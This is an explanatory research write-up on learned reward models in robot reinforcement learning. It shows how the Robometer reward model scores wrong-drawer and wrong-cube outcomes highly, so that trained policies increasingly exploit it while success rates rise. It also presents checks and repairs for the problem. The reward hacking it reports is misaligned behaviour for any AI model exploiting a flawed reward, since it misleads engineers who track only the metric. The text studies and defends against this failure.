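In October 2026, *CriticHack* showed that Robometer has a similar fault, and that a rising success rate can hide it. A simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. It succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. If it fails and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure.

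The arm's controller was a diffusion policy, which produces movements by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. After learning the task from demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in another 14.1%. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning for 5,040 attempts per run. At the end of each attempt, Robometer estimated the probability that the robot had succeeded, and this estimate was the only reward. They repeated the training with other rewards, including the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer was open. They tested each policy on the same 512 starting conditions. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

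| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measurement | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The margins of error are about 3 to 5 points, so the last figure is compatible with no change. All five Robometer runs increased both successes and wrong-object failures, as did three later repetitions. The rise in success overstates the improvement, because an attempt counts as a success even if the robot opens both drawers. The robot did this in about half of the extra successes over all eight runs.

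Robometer's published recipe penalizes the robot for every time step and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer experiments, the estimate passed this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes. It did so earlier in the failures, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 in the successes. Opening the wrong drawer therefore reduced the robot's total time penalty.

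The researchers also took policies trained in simulation and ran them on a real arm without further training. They tested three policies for each reward, with 40 trials per policy, and ran 120 trials of the starting policy.

| Policy | Successes in 120 trials | Wrong-object failures in 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 13 | 10 |
| Trained with Robometer | 21 | 29 |
| Trained with the simulator's measurement | 24 | 12 |

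The last two rows differ by 14.2 percentage points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. That interval is wide, but each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any policy trained on the simulator's measurement. Fang's robots took the wrong cup without any reward training. The starting policy here also sometimes acted on the wrong object, and training on the learned reward made this more common.

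### Why both outcomes grow

The explanation in *CriticHack* is that optimisation makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the attempts it can replace. Suppose training maximises the reward $r$ but penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour $\pi_0$. The best policy then gives each possible attempt $\tau$ the probability

$$\pi(\tau)\;\propto\;\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

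where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A smaller $\beta$ allows training to change the policy more.

The scores and starting shares below are invented. The last two columns follow from the formula.

| Outcome | Score | Share before training | Share with $\beta=0.5$ | Share with $\beta=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 20% | 48% | 90% |
| Wrong object | 0.6 | 15% | 20% | 9% |
| No contact | 0.1 | 65% | 32% | 1% |

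The average score before training is 0.335. Success and wrong-object failures both score above this, so training shifts probability to both from the "no contact" group. Success gains more, but the wrong-object share still rises from 15% to 20%. That share starts to fall only when the average score passes 0.6, because wrong-object failures then score below average.

In this example, stronger optimisation would eventually remove the problem. That is less likely on the drawer task, where Robometer gave the starting policy's successes an average score of 0.64 and its wrong-object failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, because most attempts failed without making much progress. In runs from a second starting policy, wrong-object failures became more common with each checkpoint the researchers tested.

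They also checked whether the formula predicted the size of the changes. Reweighting the first policy's attempts to match the rise in reward predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, the actual increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula can only redistribute probability among things the policy already does, but real training also produces new behaviour, which may explain part of the difference.

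If the reward model gives its highest scores to wrong-object failures, strong optimisation can replace successes with those failures. This happened when the researchers left the policy unchanged and trained only the selection of its starting noise from 24 fixed patterns. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. An engineer tracking the success rate would at least notice the drop.

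### A prediction on a second task

Predicting where the problem will occur is a better test of an explanation. In the second task, the arm has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a cube of nearly the same red nearby. The starting policy had its own shortcut of mostly choosing a cube by position. Stacking the wrong cube therefore replaced stacking the right one, so the relevant comparison was between the scores for those two outcomes.

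Robometer's scores also depended more on where the cube had been than on which cube it was:

| Cube that the robot stacked | From the first position | From the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Requested red cube | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red cube | 0.52 | 0.67 |

With the requested cube in the first position, the wrong cube scores higher (0.67 to 0.55), so the researchers predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks. With the cubes swapped, the requested cube scores higher (0.73 to 0.52), so they predicted no increase. They also predicted no increase for a third arrangement, in which the requested cube was back in the first position but the other cube was sometimes blue. Blue cubes scored very low, which made the first position the better choice overall.

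They recorded the three predictions before training, and all were right. They did three runs per arrangement and tested each run on 128 attempts for each colour of the other cube. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two, where success reached 88% and 84%. This is strong evidence for the rule, because swapping two cubes was enough to reverse the effect of the same reward model on the same policy.

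### Why the usual checks pass

Before using a reward model, engineers check that it scores successes above failures. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Robometer reached 0.850 for the first drawer policy, which looks good.

That figure combines two very different results. Of the policy's 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other kinds. Robometer scored successes above the other kinds 91.4% of the time, but above wrong-object failures only 53.9% of the time. The overall figure is the weighted average:

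$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

The easy cases hide the weakness because they outnumber the hard ones by almost five to one. A reward model can score every success above every failure, pass this check, and still increase wrong-object failures, as the invented scores show.

The second check is whether success rises during training, and it did. But a policy's success rate doesn't show how its remaining failures have changed. The correlation of 0.83 in *RoboReward* has the same limit, because it relates a reward model's accuracy to the success of the resulting policy.

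### Changing only the instruction

The researchers tested whether Robometer's scores depended on which drawer the instruction named. They rescored 3,584 recorded attempts, changing the instructions but keeping the videos the same, which makes this a counterfactual test of the reward model.

| Instruction | Average score when the middle drawer opened | Average score when the upper drawer opened instead |
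|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The scores drop sharply when the instruction asks for a different kind of task, but barely change when it names a different drawer. When the instruction is "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still score higher than attempts that opened the top one. RoboReward-8B makes the same error, giving the middle-drawer attempts 4.91 out of 5 and the top-drawer attempts 4.83.

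Trying to correct for this by subtracting the score for the top drawer from the score for the middle one would make the reward worse. The difference is −0.068 for attempts that opened the right drawer and +0.017 for those that opened the wrong one.

This may result from the training data. Liang and colleagues drew their mismatched videos from different tasks across the whole collection, and many of those probably differ in action or setting as well as in the object. A network can learn to reject such videos from the general look of the task, without learning which object a word like "middle" refers to. This would be the same kind of vision shortcut that Fang and colleagues found in policies. *CriticHack* recommends training on videos of the same action applied to another object in the same scene.

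### A check before training

The rule leads to a check that needs only the starting policy:

1. Run the policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they can replace. If theirs is higher, expect training to make them more common.

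The check was right in all nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward that the researchers tried, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. That is few enough for a person to label from videos, so the check also works on a real robot. In the starting policy's 120 trials on the real arm, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, far above the average of 0.10 across all 120.

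However, the check covers only mistakes that the starting policy already makes and that someone has thought to label. The starting policy made 10 wrong-object failures in its trials on the real arm, which was enough to show the problem. A much rarer mistake might not appear in those trials, but the policy might still learn to exploit it during training, as with the older image classifiers.

### Putting the other objects back

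When the check flags a reward, the *CriticHack* repair changes the images that the reward model receives. After each attempt, the computer restores the simulator's record of the scene at each of the eight frames that Robometer scores. It returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named objects where they were in that frame, and draws the frame again. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show both the middle and upper drawers closed, so there is little to reward.

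| Attempts by the starting drawer policy | Average score, original frames | Average score, redrawn frames |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Wrong-object failures | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| All attempts | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Wrong-object failures now score below the overall average, so the check predicts no increase. Over three training runs, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's measurement. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised wrong-object stacks to 69%, the repair eliminated them, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained with the repaired reward had 13 wrong-object failures and 22 successes in 120 trials, compared with 29 wrong-object failures and 21 successes for the original Robometer policies.

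Two controls support the explanation. Redrawing the frames without moving anything back did not help, and 47 to 91 of 128 stacking attempts still ended with the wrong object stacked. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved more than 1 mm was too strict. In the drawer task, another drawer had moved that far in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, and training with this rule cut successes to 25 in 512 attempts.

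The repair requires training in a simulator that records where every object is, and a way to determine which objects the instruction names. It also hides side effects instead of penalising them. If a robot knocked over a glass while opening the right drawer, the redrawn frames would show the glass upright. An instruction such as "clear the table" may name none of the objects that have to move, so the redrawn frames could show them still on the table after the robot had cleared it.

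Another option is a classifier trained on the simulator's record of which attempts succeeded. In six runs from the second starting policy, this raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. But each task needs its own classifier and labels, which general reward models are supposed to make unnecessary.

### Teaching reward models about wrong objects

Some reward models learn progress only from videos matched with the correct instruction. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) labels later frames as further along and pairs every frame with the task it came from. Reinforcement learning with the resulting rewards raised average success in simulation, and weighting training data by the progress scores improved policies on four real tasks. But videos labelled this way contain no examples of the right action on the wrong object.

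In *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) train on such examples. They edit frames from successful videos so that the robot handles the wrong object or something else replaces the target object. A frame halfway through the original video has a target score of 0.5, and its edited counterpart has −0.5. Harmless edits, such as a new background or an irrelevant extra object, leave the target score at 0.5. Training on both kinds of edit means the network has to learn which changes matter for the task.

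Policies trained with this reward model succeeded 86.8% of the time on average in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark, and completed 71 of 80 insertions on a real robot. These results are promising, but success rates alone can't show whether the edited examples reduced wrong-object failures. The check from *CriticHack* would be a natural next test.

### A reward given too early

False successes can also cause a simpler failure, in which the robot never learns the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (June 2026), Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues used an off-the-shelf vision-language model to classify whether a simulated robot had completed its task, with the yes-or-no output as the reward. On a nut-assembly task, the reward rose during training although the robot never succeeded. The model often output yes too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object it had to place.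 Unlike the drawer failure, this one is obvious to anyone who measures true success.

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction given to the vision-language model and leaves the model itself unchanged. It starts from a few demonstrations, three per task in simulation, and cuts each into clips that end at successive moments. The model should answer yes only for clips in which the robot has finished. A second vision-language model looks at examples of wrong answers and proposes a new wording, which replaces the old one if it scores better on

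$$\text{TNR}+0.01\times\text{TPR}$$

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the model correctly rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. TPR has a small weight because rewarding a failure was judged more harmful than missing a success.

For a task that involves moving a can, the model accepted 26.1% of unfinished clips and every finished one with the original instruction, for a score of 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. With the best new wording, it accepted no unfinished clips and 68.8% of finished ones, for a score of about 1.007. A wording that made the model always answer no would score 1, almost as high, but would give the robot no reward. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore repeat the search from different starting points and keep the best result.

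Policies trained with the new wordings had success rates up to 40% higher on simulated tasks. When a real arm learned to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction and similar to the rate with a hand-written test of success. These results are averages over three training runs. Some wordings were odd, including one that called a blue stick red because the model got its colour wrong in the same way. A wording like that may stop working if the camera or lighting changes, and the researchers acknowledge that their method could overfit to the few demonstrations it uses.

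It also may not prevent the failure in the drawer task. All the clips come from demonstrations of the right task, so the unfinished ones show a robot that hasn't finished yet, and none show a robot that has completed the task on the wrong object. With a given wording, the model could classify every clip correctly and still reward a robot for opening the upper drawer.
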